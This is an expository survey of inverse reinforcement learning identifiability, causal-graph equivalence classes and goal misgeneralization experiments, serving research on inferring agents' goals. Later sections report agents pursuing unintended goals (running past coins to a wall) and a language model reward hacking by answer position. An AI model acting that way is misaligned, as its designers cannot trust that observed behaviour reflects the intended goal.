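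Cao and colleagues describe this as a conditioning problem. They compare the matrix's largest singular value with its second smallest, because the constant makes the smallest always zero. If the ratio is large, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper on transferable rewards shows that passing the rank test for two environments doesn't guarantee a transferable reward when the observer has only demonstrations, not the exact policy. It instead uses the angle between the two environments' sets of potential-shaping rewards, leaving aside the constants they share. If the angle is large enough, a reward function that fits both agents' behavior well also works well under any other transition probabilities. In the two-state example, the angle is 32 degrees with the dead switch and 0.2 degrees with the switch that fails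 1% of the time.

When the angle between the old environment and a new one is small, it is safer to carry a learned reward over to the new one, but watching the agent there would add little information about its goal.

### Rewards on transitions need many environments

If the reward can depend on the next state, two environments are almost never enough to identify it. Counting equations gives a lower bound on how many environments are needed to identify a softmax agent's reward. The bound follows from the number of free dimensions in a single environment and is not a published theorem.

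Suppose γ is the same everywhere and only the transition probabilities change. The reward has n²k numbers. Potential shaping uses up n dimensions that affect no decision in any environment with that γ, so the observer needs n²k − n independent constraints. Each environment supplies at most n(k − 1), one for each independent action probability. The number of environments must therefore be at least

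$$\frac{n^2k-n}{n(k-1)} = \frac{nk-1}{k-1} = n + \frac{n-1}{k-1}$$

| States | Actions | Environments for a state-action reward | Environments for a transition reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | at least 19 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | at least 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | at least 11 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | at least 133 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 | at least 1,365 |

The last row is for an agent that might care about ten yes-or-no variables. Two environments are enough for a state-action reward only if they are value-distinguishing. The minimum for a transition reward may also be too few if the environments are poorly chosen, since thirteen copies of the same environment would provide no more information than one.

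Each new state raises the bound by a little more than one environment. Each new action lowers it slightly, because the agent compares more alternatives in every environment. If there is more than one state, the bound stays above n, the number of states, however many actions are added. To learn how much an agent values each of the n states an action might lead to, the observer has to see that action lead there with different probabilities, and each environment has only one set of probabilities.

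An observer who wants to predict behavior in one new environment can watch the agent there instead of learning a transition reward that is valid in every environment. The bound matters for predicting in advance how the agent would act under any transition probabilities.

### When other agents are part of the environment

An action's outcome can also depend on what someone else does. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a softmax follower who responds to it. Their main application is wildlife protection, where rangers choose patrols and poachers choose where to hunt.

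Suppose a poacher can go to either of two sites, and rangers guard each site half the time. One poacher gains 1 from visiting an unguarded site and loses 1 at a guarded one. A second poacher gains and loses nothing at either. Both expect 0 at each site, so both divide their visits evenly, and an observer cannot distinguish them however much data is collected under this patrol. If the rangers instead stay at one site permanently, the first poacher, with β = 1, goes to the unguarded site 88% of the time, while the second still goes there half the time.

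Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the observer watches only one fixed policy, whichever it is, no method can guarantee a good policy for the leader with a probability above one half, even with unlimited data. The leader can avoid this by varying its policy, since each new policy puts the follower in a new environment.

Each leader policy reveals the average difference in reward between every pair of the follower's actions, weighted by how often the leader takes each of its own actions. If β is known, a leader with five actions therefore needs five linearly independent policies to learn everything about the follower's rewards that can affect the follower's choices. The number of policies needed equals the number of leader actions, regardless of how many actions the follower has.

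Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm picks policies expected to be informative about the follower's reward. After K interactions, the leader's expected loss is at most proportional to √(d/K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe the reward. No method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. But the guarantee requires an initial phase whose length grows exponentially with β times the size of the rewards, because a follower with strong preferences and little noise rarely takes an inferior action. In a simulated poaching game, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed all the alternatives, including methods that could sample from a known equilibrium.

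### Learning the set from finite data

Even within one environment, an observer must estimate the agent's policy from a limited number of choices. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, ask how many samples it takes to learn an optimal agent's whole consistent set. They let the observer ask for the agent's action in any state and assume a linear environment, in which a few known features of states and actions determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities.

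Lazzati and colleagues prove that even under these favorable assumptions, the number of samples of the agent's behavior must grow at least in proportion to the number of states. With a continuous state space, no finite number is enough. This is because the observer has to learn the agent's policy. If the observer already knows the policy exactly, the further exploration needed to learn the set depends on the number of features, not on the number of states.

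The consistent set can also exclude reward functions that are only slightly wrong. In an example from the same paper, a diner values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so always picks the muffin. A reward function that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is nearly right, but the consistent set excludes it, just as it excludes one that assigns 1 to the soup and −1 to the other two.

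Lazzati and colleagues propose a graded measure instead. The incompatibility of a reward function r with the agent's policy π is what the agent loses, by the standard of r, through following π:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi}(r)$$

Here J^π(r) is the expected total reward of π, and J*(r) is the highest any policy could achieve. Swapping the muffin and the cake gives an incompatibility of 0.01, and the reward function that favors the soup has an incompatibility of 2. The consistent set contains exactly the reward functions with an incompatibility of 0. Raising the permitted incompatibility enlarges the set.

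An algorithm based on this measure takes one candidate reward function at a time and estimates its incompatibility, so it never has to describe the whole set. In a linear environment, the number of trajectories it needs from the agent is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^3 d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

ignoring further logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in a trajectory, d the number of features, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. Doubling the features doubles the bound and halving the error quadruples it, but the number of states does not appear. The algorithm also has to explore the environment itself, and the bound for that part doesn't depend on the number of states either. Without the linear structure, nk takes the place of d in the bound on trajectories, so the number of states matters again.

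The gain comes from asking an easier question rather than learning more about the diner. A reward function that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at −1 and the soup at 1 also has an incompatibility of 0.01, although it is badly wrong about the cake and the soup. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot identify the true reward any better than the consistent set can. The measure also depends on the scale of the reward function. Dividing the function that favors the soup by 1,000 reduces its incompatibility from 2 to 0.002, so it meets a threshold of 0.01 even though it still ranks the soup first.

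### Situations the agent never meets

More data of the same kind cannot help with states the agent never visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, from a given starting distribution, a policy is optimal for a softmax agent if and only if it produces the same distribution of trajectories as the softmax policy, so what it would do in situations with zero probability doesn't affect whether it is optimal. They also prove that all softmax agents, whatever their rewards, give zero probability to the same sets of trajectories. In a finite environment, the states such an agent never visits are therefore the ones it cannot reach, and their absence from the data gives no information about its goal.

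If an agent has k actions, each state it can't reach adds k free dimensions to a state-action reward instead of one. Suppose a softmax agent has 4 actions and can reach only 7 of 10 states. Potential shaping leaves 7 dimensions free, and another 12 are free because the agent never acts in the other three states. The total is 19, compared with 10 if it could reach every state. A second environment can remove these 12 dimensions only if it lets the agent reach the missing states or starts it in them.

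States that the agent can reach may still be missing from any realistic dataset. If a softmax agent with λ = 1 can reach a state only by choosing, twice in a row, an action worth 10 less than the best one, it gets there about once in 485 million attempts. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the graded measure to fixed datasets that cover only part of an environment. Its bound on the data needed to estimate the transition probabilities is inversely proportional to a measure of the dataset's coverage, so rare situations can make the bound very large.

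For rewards built from a fixed list of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the estimated feature weights falls in proportion to one over the number of trajectories. But this error counts each direction in the space of weights according to how strongly it affects behavior, so directions with little effect can remain very uncertain, and no amount of data can determine those with no effect. For softmax agents, the directions with no effect are the same whatever the agent's actual goal, so an observer can calculate what an environment will leave hidden before watching the agent there, and use that to choose a more informative environment.

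## How many causal graphs fit the same data

To predict what an agent will do with a new option, an observer needs to know what the agent thinks the option would cause. Suppose the lit rooms in a building tend to be the warm ones, and an agent likes warmth. Someone then installs light switches. If the agent thinks the lamps heat the rooms, it will turn them on. If it thinks the lamps come on automatically in warm rooms, it has no reason to touch the switches. Records of which rooms were lit and which were warm fit both beliefs, however long the records are. An observer could therefore know the agent's goal and all the data it learned from, and still not know whether it will use the switches.

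*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that observing a competent agent in one environment lets us only partly predict its choices in another, because different world models can fit the same observations and favor different actions.

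One way to measure this ambiguity is to count the causal graphs that fit the same passive data. This count doesn't give the number of possible goals, because an agent that likes warmth and one that hates it could share the same causal graph.

### Which graphs passive data cannot separate

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. It is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, if following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and conditionally independent given a third if knowing one doesn't help once the third is known.

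Suppose that rain (X) makes a road wet (Y), and a wet road makes cars skid (Z). The graph is X→Y→Z. Rain helps to predict skidding, but not for someone who already knows whether the road is wet, so X and Z are dependent but conditionally independent given Y. The graphs X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z imply exactly the same. The rules of probability show why:

$$P(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,P(z\mid y) = P(z)\,P(y\mid z)\,P(x\mid y) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

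The three expressions describe data from X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z, in that order. If one of these graphs can produce a given set of data, so can the other two.

In the graph X→Y←Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known. For example, a flashlight (Y) works only if its battery (X) and its bulb (Z) are both good. Knowing the state of the battery doesn't help predict the state of the bulb. But if the flashlight is dead and the battery is good, the bulb must be broken. Two arrows that point to the same variable, from variables with no arrow between them, form an unshielded collider, called a collider below.

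Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. Unlimited passive data therefore reveal every link but only some of the directions. This assumes that the data contain no accidental independences and that the observer knows nothing about the mathematical form of the relationships. Such knowledge can sometimes settle more directions. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) uses Verma and Pearl's test to count the classes.

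With three variables, a complete list is short enough to check by hand:

| Arrows | Graphs | Classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 in half of the classes, 1 in the others |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 11 | 2.27 on average |

The six graphs with three arrows link every pair of variables, so they have no colliders, and each corresponds to a different causal order. In general, a class of fully linked graphs on m variables has m! members, and no class is larger.

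### Small classes on average

Gillispie and Perlman's program generated the DAGs with up to ten variables and sorted them into classes. The ten-variable case took nearly 2,253 hours of processor time, and Bertran Steinsky later found that its count of more than a quintillion classes was 40 too low. Madigan's *Number of essential graphs with n nodes* lists the corrected number of classes for up to 13 variables. The number of graphs comes from *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

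| Variables | Graphs | Classes | Average graphs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.73 |
| 13 | 1.9 × 10³¹ | 5.0 × 10³⁰ | 3.74 |

The number of graphs that remain hardly grows after the first few variables, but their share of all graphs falls sharply. The average class contains one eleventh of all graphs when there are three variables and less than one part in 10¹⁸ when there are ten.

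A few classes are far larger than average. With ten variables, 99% of classes have at most 24 members, but the largest has 3,628,800. About 27% of classes have a single member, so passive data would identify those graphs completely. Sonntag, Peña and Gómez-Olmedo, in *Approximate Counting of Graphical Models Via MCMC Revisited*, used random sampling to estimate the ratio for up to 31 variables. The average class still seemed small, and most classes were close to the average size.

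Estimates differ on the average number of graphs per class when graphs are large. Gillispie and Perlman estimate about 3.75 (0.267 classes per graph), while Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, quote 3.94 from simulations. The exact counts support the lower figure. The average rises by 0.0030 from 11 variables to 12 and by 0.0015 from 12 to 13, and if the increases keep halving, it will level off at about 3.74.

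The figure of 3.94 seems to come from a different calculation in Bernstein and Tetali's *A Note on Sampling Graphical Markov Models* (2017). They multiply the ratio of graphs to single-member classes, about 13.65, by a constant of about 0.289 that appears when they count certain families of graphs. The product is not the number of graphs per class, and the theorems of Schmid and Sly don't depend on it.

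### A bound for random graphs

The average class size understates the ambiguity for a randomly chosen graph, because larger classes are more likely to contain that graph. With three variables, the average class has 2.27 members, but a randomly chosen graph belongs to a class with 3.16 members on average.

Schmid and Sly prove that this second average also stays below a fixed limit, however many variables there are. If G is a DAG chosen uniformly at random and M(G) is its class, then for large t

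$$P\left(|M(G)| > t\right) \le C \exp\left(-(\log t)^{1+\alpha}\right)$$

with α = 1/20 and a constant C that doesn't depend on the number of variables. The right side falls faster than any power of t, so a random graph hardly ever belongs to one of the enormous classes.

Passive data fix the direction of an arrow v→w if some third variable also has an arrow to w but no link to v, which makes w a collider. Suppose half of all pairs are linked, at random. Each variable early enough in the causal order to affect w then has a one in four chance of fixing the arrow, and one such variable is enough. With 20 candidates, the probability that none does is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The direction stays ambiguous mainly for arrows near the start of the causal order, where variables have few possible causes.

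Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues (2019) simulated random causal graphs in *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models*. With 30 variables and half of all pairs linked, a graph has about 218 arrows, and passive data left the direction of only 3.4 of them undetermined on average. They combined the simulation with a theorem to show, with 99% confidence, that this average stays below 3.5 for any number of variables.

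If an agent's world model were a graph of this kind, adding variables would barely increase uncertainty about which way its arrows point.

### Sparse graphs and reversible arrows

A uniformly random DAG links about half of all pairs of variables, so with 100 variables, each would have a direct causal link to about 50 others. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) expect useful real-world causal structures to be much sparser, and they prove that the reassuring result fails for sparse graphs.

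In their model, each possible arrow is present with probability p, and graphs with cycles are discarded and drawn again. With p = 1/2, this gives the uniform distribution that Schmid and Sly studied. Jahn and colleagues let p shrink as variables are added. It must stay at or above 6/m, where m is the number of variables, and must become small compared with 1/log m. The probability that the class of a random graph has at least

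$$2^{\,c\,/\,\left(p\,\log^2(1/p)\right)}$$

members, for some positive constant c, then approaches 1 as m grows. The size of the class is thus nearly exponential in 1/p. If each variable has a fixed number of links on average, p is proportional to 1/m, and the exponent grows almost as fast as the number of variables.

The proof involves finding arrows that can be reversed without leaving the class. David Chickering showed in 1995 that an arrow v→w is reversible in this way exactly when v and w have the same direct causes, apart from v itself. In X←Y→Z, each arrow is reversible because Y has no causes and is the only cause of X and Z. But reversing both produces the collider X→Y←Z, which is in a different class. Two reversible arrows that share a variable may therefore give only three equivalent graphs instead of four.

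Reversing an arrow changes the direct causes of only its two endpoints, so any reversible arrow that shares no variable with it stays reversible. A set of k reversible arrows, no two of which share a variable, therefore gives at least 2^k equivalent graphs.

Suppose that four switches each control one lamp, and that all four lamps add to the brightness of a hall. The arrows from the lamps to the brightness form colliders, so passive data determine their directions. But the switches have no causes in the graph, and each lamp's only cause is its switch, so each of the four arrows from switch to lamp can be reversed independently. The class of graphs that fit the same data therefore has 2⁴ = 16 members. With ten switches and ten lamps, it has 1,024.

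Sparse random graphs contain many pairs like these. Jahn and colleagues sort the variables into layers, where the first layer contains the variables without causes and the second contains those whose causes all lie in the first. If a variable in the second layer has only one cause, the arrow from that cause is reversible. In a sparse graph, both layers are large and a constant fraction of the second layer has only one cause. These causes are spread widely enough that many of the pairs don't overlap. In a uniformly random graph, each of the first two layers usually contains only a few variables.

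The theorem gives a growth rate, and its explicit guarantee is very weak for graphs of realistic size. The number of separate reversible arrows that the proof guarantees is

$$\frac{1}{16e^5\,p\,\log^2(1/p)}$$

With a million variables and p = 6/m, this is less than one. Jahn and colleagues note that their results are asymptotic and call for numerical studies of smaller graphs. Katz and colleagues provide some of that evidence with simulations of graphs of up to 110 variables. In sparser graphs, the number of undetermined arrows rose more gradually as variables were added but leveled off higher. Classes were also larger when a fifth of all pairs were linked than when half were, although the number of undetermined arrows was similar.

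### Hidden causes and feedback

DAGs of observed variables leave out hidden common causes and feedback loops, both of which occur often in the world. Jahn and colleagues show that allowing either one can make the classes of graphs that fit the same data much larger.

When some causes are hidden, an observer may not even know which arrows exist. Suppose an advertisement brings people into a store, visits lead to purchases, and income, which nobody records, affects both visits and purchases. Advertisement and purchases are dependent because the advertisement works through visits. They stay dependent among visitors, because those who came without seeing the advertisement are likely to have higher incomes. Something other than the advertisement brought them in, and income also affects what they buy. A direct arrow from advertisement to purchases would add no new dependence, so no test of conditional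 independence can detect it.

A random graph with hidden causes contains this three-variable pattern, with or without the extra arrow, in a constant fraction of all triples. Jahn and colleagues select triples that share at most one variable with each other, so that each extra arrow can be present or absent independently of the rest. For large m, the expected number of equivalent graphs is at least about

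$$2^{\,m^2/168}$$

Doubling the number of variables quadruples the exponent.

In a graph with feedback, the data can leave the direction of a whole loop undetermined. For example, the loop A→B→C→A with an outside cause W→B has the same conditional independences as the reversed loop A→C→B→A with W→A. A graph with k loops of at least three variables each, no two sharing a variable, belongs to a class of at least 2^k equivalent graphs. If every possible arrow is present with probability one half, about a quarter of all groups of three variables contain such a loop. Dividing m variables into m/3 groups of three therefore gives about m/12 separate loops, and the expected size of the class is at least 2^(m/12), or 1,024 for 120 variables.

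Jahn and colleagues note that nearly all graphs of these two kinds have exponentially large classes, so the averages don't come from a few extreme cases. But both results are for uniformly random graphs, which are dense. In the first, half of all pairs of variables share a hidden cause. Jahn and colleagues' objection to uniformly random DAGs applies here too, and no theorem yet covers sparse graphs with a few hidden causes or loops. The patterns that create the ambiguity involve only three or four variables each, so realistic graphs could easily contain some of them.

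Hidden causes also leave ambiguity when the observer knows the whole graph, so counting graphs understates how many world models fit the data. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and unrecorded factors such as a patient's fitness affect both blood pressure and the outcome. They construct two models with this same graph that predict identical data for both treatments. The models make different predictions for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. In one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. An AI that maximizes success would therefore choose the second treatment under one model and the first under the other.

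### How interventions split a class

An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts every arrow leading into it. An observer who flips the switch in a cold, dark room learns whether lamps produce warmth, because the room's temperature no longer influences the lamp. An agent that hasn't seen the result may still believe the opposite.

The class that contains X→Y→Z shows how much the choice of variable matters. The table lists which other variables respond to each intervention:

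| True graph | Set X | Set Y | Set Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | Y and Z | Z | none |
| X←Y←Z | none | X | X and Y |
| X←Y→Z | none | X and Z | none |

Setting Y identifies the graph in one experiment. Setting X or Z only separates one graph from the other two, so it may not identify the graph.

Graphs that remain indistinguishable after a given set of interventions form an interventional Markov equivalence class. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) gives a fast test for whether two DAGs belong to the same class. They must have the same links and colliders, and their links must still match after each intervention removes the arrows into the variables it sets. Setting X leaves both links in X→Y→Z but removes the link between X and Y in X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z. Those two graphs are both left with only the link between Y and Z, so the intervention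 cannot distinguish them from each other.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments are enough to identify any DAG when there are no hidden causes and data are unlimited. If each experiment sets one variable, m − 1 experiments are enough for m ≥ 3 variables, and in the worst case every strategy needs that many. The worst case occurs when every pair of variables is linked and the experimenter starts with the last variable in the causal order. With three variables, nothing responds to that first intervention, which leaves two of the six possible orders.

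Randomizing many variables at once greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. Each pair of variables needs at least one experiment that randomizes one of them and leaves the other alone. One can number the variables in binary, then randomize those whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so every pair gets such an experiment. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that m variables require log₂ m, rounded down, plus 1 experiments in the worst case, counting a round of passive observation as an experiment. For 1,000 variables, that means 10 experiments, compared with 999 if each randomizes a single variable.

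Typical graphs need fewer interventions, at least if they are dense. Katz and colleagues prove that the expected number of single-variable interventions needed approaches a constant as variables are added, if the share of linked pairs stays fixed. In their simulations with half of the pairs linked, one intervention identified the whole graph about half the time and two did so nearly always, even with 110 variables. With a tenth of the pairs linked and more than 30 variables, one or two interventions hardly improved the chance of identifying the graph. Katz and colleagues explain that sparse graphs often fall into separate parts, and an intervention in one part reveals nothing about the others.

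Likewise, in the example of the switches and lamps, setting one switch shows the direction of its arrow and reduces the 16 possible graphs to 8, but leaves the other three arrows undetermined. In general, if a graph has k reversible arrows that share no variables, each single-variable intervention can determine the direction of at most one of them, so identifying the graph takes at least k such interventions. Randomizing all the switches independently in one experiment would determine the direction of every arrow.

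Experimenters often can't choose the best variables to set. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies the case where each variable has the same chance of being set, and it allows for hidden common causes. In both dense and sparse random graphs, the expected number of arrows with the wrong direction is at most proportional to the number of variables, m. A dense graph has on the order of m² arrows, so the share that is wrong falls toward zero as variables are added. A sparse graph has only on the order of m arrows, so the bound on the share stays constant, and adding variables doesn't guarantee greater accuracy even if the experimenter keeps setting the same fraction of them.

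## Which variables an agent cares about and what it believes

A causal graph can represent how an agent thinks the world works, but not what it wants. *Robust agents learn causal world models* represents both with a causal influence diagram, which adds two kinds of node to a causal graph. A square decision node stands for the agent's choice, and a diamond-shaped utility node stands for the quantity it tries to maximize. Circles stand for the other variables. Dashed arrows into the square come from whatever the agent observes before it chooses, and arrows into the diamond come from the variables that directly determine its utility. The diagram gives probabilities for the circles, while the agent's policy gives them for the square.

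In the building where lit rooms tend to be warm, an agent's diagram has an arrow to utility from warmth if the agent likes warmth, or from light if it likes light. Whichever it likes, the diagram also has an arrow from light to warmth if the agent thinks the lamps heat the rooms.

An agent's goal structure is the set of variables with arrows into its utility node. It shows which variables matter to the agent, but not how much they matter or whether the agent likes or dislikes them, so infinitely many reward functions share each structure. The number of structures is finite, so an observer can count those that fit the agent's behavior and calculate what share of all structures they make up.

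### Variables that always move together

Suppose a mouse learns to run mazes where the cheese always lies on a dish. Its utility node could have an arrow from the cheese, from the dish or from both, and the mouse would take the same path in all three cases.

Suppose that an agent clearly values c attributes of its situation, and that two variables track each attribute and always agree in training. Each attribute allows three structures, so 3^c structures are consistent with the agent's behavior. There are 2c variables, and each may or may not have an arrow into the utility node, so 4^c structures are possible overall.

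| Valued attributes | Possible structures | Structures that fit | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 243 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 5.6% |

As with the menus, adding attributes increases the number of structures that fit but reduces their share of all possible structures. Giving each attribute a third variable that always agrees with the other two increases both. Seven structures then fit for each attribute, so with five attributes the number rises from 243 to 16,807 and the share from 24% to 51%. The third variable adds another explanation for the same choices without giving the agent something else to choose between, as a new attribute would.

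Suppose the agent is softmax with known β, and its utility is a weighted sum of the variables. Its choices then reveal the sum of the two weights in each pair, but not how it divides between them, which leaves c dimensions free. A mouse might give the cheese a weight of 1 and the dish 0, or the cheese 3 and the dish −2. An agent that seems to ignore an attribute could even have two strong preferences that cancel out.

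An observer can separate a pair by putting the cheese in one corner and the dish in another. If the mouse runs to the dish, the observer can rule out only the structure in which the cheese alone matters, because the mouse may like both and prefer the dish. To find out whether the cheese matters at all, the observer has to offer it in a maze with no dish. Fully settling one pair divides the number of remaining structures by three, from 243 to 81 when there are five pairs.

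### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an experiment around variables like these. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a coin. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

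Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and ran competently to the far right, but it generally ignored the coin. They use the term goal misgeneralization for cases in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. They compare the problem to the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe. The designers knew which reward function they had used, but they couldn't tell from the agent's behavior in the training levels which goal it had learned.

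In the training levels, the agent could have been pursuing at least three things: the coin, the wall or being far to the right. It could have valued any one of these or any combination of them, which gives seven possibilities. To test the wall, the researchers let the agent pass through it. The agent kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the wall was evidently not its target.

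A second network in the same agent, called the critic, estimates future reward, and training uses these estimates to improve the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic therefore responded to different variables, and neither responded much to the coin. If different parts of an agent point to different goals, there may be no single answer to what the agent's goal is.

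In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape. Nothing in the training data favored color, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method. An observer who knew only the training mazes could not have predicted it.

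### Later experiments with coins and cheese

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may have nothing to do with the coin, since an agent that has learned to avoid monsters and lava survives long enough to run into more coins. The standard agent's success rate was therefore very weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

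More varied training levels help agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%.

But a few separating levels aren't always enough, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a rival goal recommend different behavior in 1% of training levels. An agent with the rival goal can then score at most 0.01 below the best possible average, so if training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of that average, it may leave the agent with the rival goal. An observer who saw what the agent did in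 those rare levels could tell the two goals apart, but would have a 37% chance of seeing none of them in 100 randomly chosen training levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10% in three kinds of maze. With standard training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of them until the share reached about 10%. In the third, which had cheese and a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. They also tried methods that select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These are often the separating levels, because an agent with the wrong goal does badly there. The most advanced version worked at every share above zero that they tested, but it required the best possible score for each level, which designers usually don't know.

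The same kind of confusion can arise in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose answers by their position.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the far wall, where the coin used to be. They then trained two other systems to decide when the agent should ask. One received the whole screen as input and asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and asked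 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the coin cannot be part of the agent's goal structure, and an observer with access to the agent's internals could rule out four of the seven structures built from the coin, the wall and the right-hand side. The observer could never rule these out from behavior in the training levels alone.

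### A known goal with an unknown world model

An observer who knows exactly which variable an agent wants to maximize may still be unable to predict its choices. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows this variable and that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action match what happens in its training environment. Several world models can still fit, such as the two in the previous section's medical example.

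In that example, there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody records:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Unhealthy | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Healthy | Works | Works |
| 5 | Unhealthy | Fails | Fails |

The first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the AI normally chooses the second. What will it do for patients on the drug that keeps blood pressure healthy?

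The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. The second treatment works for both types and the first only for type 4, so the second leads by 0.2 when averaged over all patients. The other 60% have never had healthy blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond. In the world model most favorable to the first treatment, the first works for all of these patients and the second for none. This subtracts 0.6 from the second treatment's lead, leaving it behind by 0.4. In the world model most favorable to the second treatment, the second leads by 0.8.

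Bellot and colleagues define an AI's preference gap as the difference in expected utility between two actions, according to the AI's own world model. The gap in favor of the second treatment can be as low as −0.4, and the gap in favor of the first as low as −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The AI's behavior still provides some information, since without it both bounds would be −1.

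Their Theorem 1 gives the condition under which an observer can rule out an action after someone fixes certain variables. Some alternative must beat the action even if we assume the worst about every case in which those variables had other values during training, namely that the alternative always fails and the action always succeeds. If no alternative meets this condition, then for every alternative there is a world model that fits all the data and favors the action over it.

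In the medical example, the second treatment works for every patient with healthy blood pressure, and the first works for half of them. If a share h of patients start with healthy blood pressure, the second treatment has a guaranteed lead of 0.5h, and the response of the remaining 1 − h is unknown. The observer can rule out the first treatment only if 0.5h is greater than 1 − h, which requires h to be above two thirds. The actual share is 40%, so the observer cannot rule out the first treatment.

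If the AI's actions don't affect the fixed variables, the observer can't rule out any action unless those variables had the fixed values in more than half of the training cases, however large the action's disadvantage in those cases. This condition is harder to meet when more variables are fixed at once. Suppose each of several independent variables has its usual value 90% of the time, and a new environment fixes all of them at those values. That combination occurs in 53% of training cases with six variables but only 48% with seven, so with seven the observer can't rule out any action.

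Watching the AI in other environments can tighten the bounds if the AI is grounded in those environments too. Vague warnings to the AI make its behavior harder to predict. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, then by Theorem 3 the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the training data.

Loosening the other assumptions also widens the range. If the AI may misjudge the probability of any event in its training environment by up to 0.1, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. The AI might also have learned to care about a proxy for health instead of the marker that doctors measure. If the proxy indicates health at least 90% of the time when the marker does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the marker, both bounds are −1, and the AI's behavior provides no information about its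 preferences under the drug.

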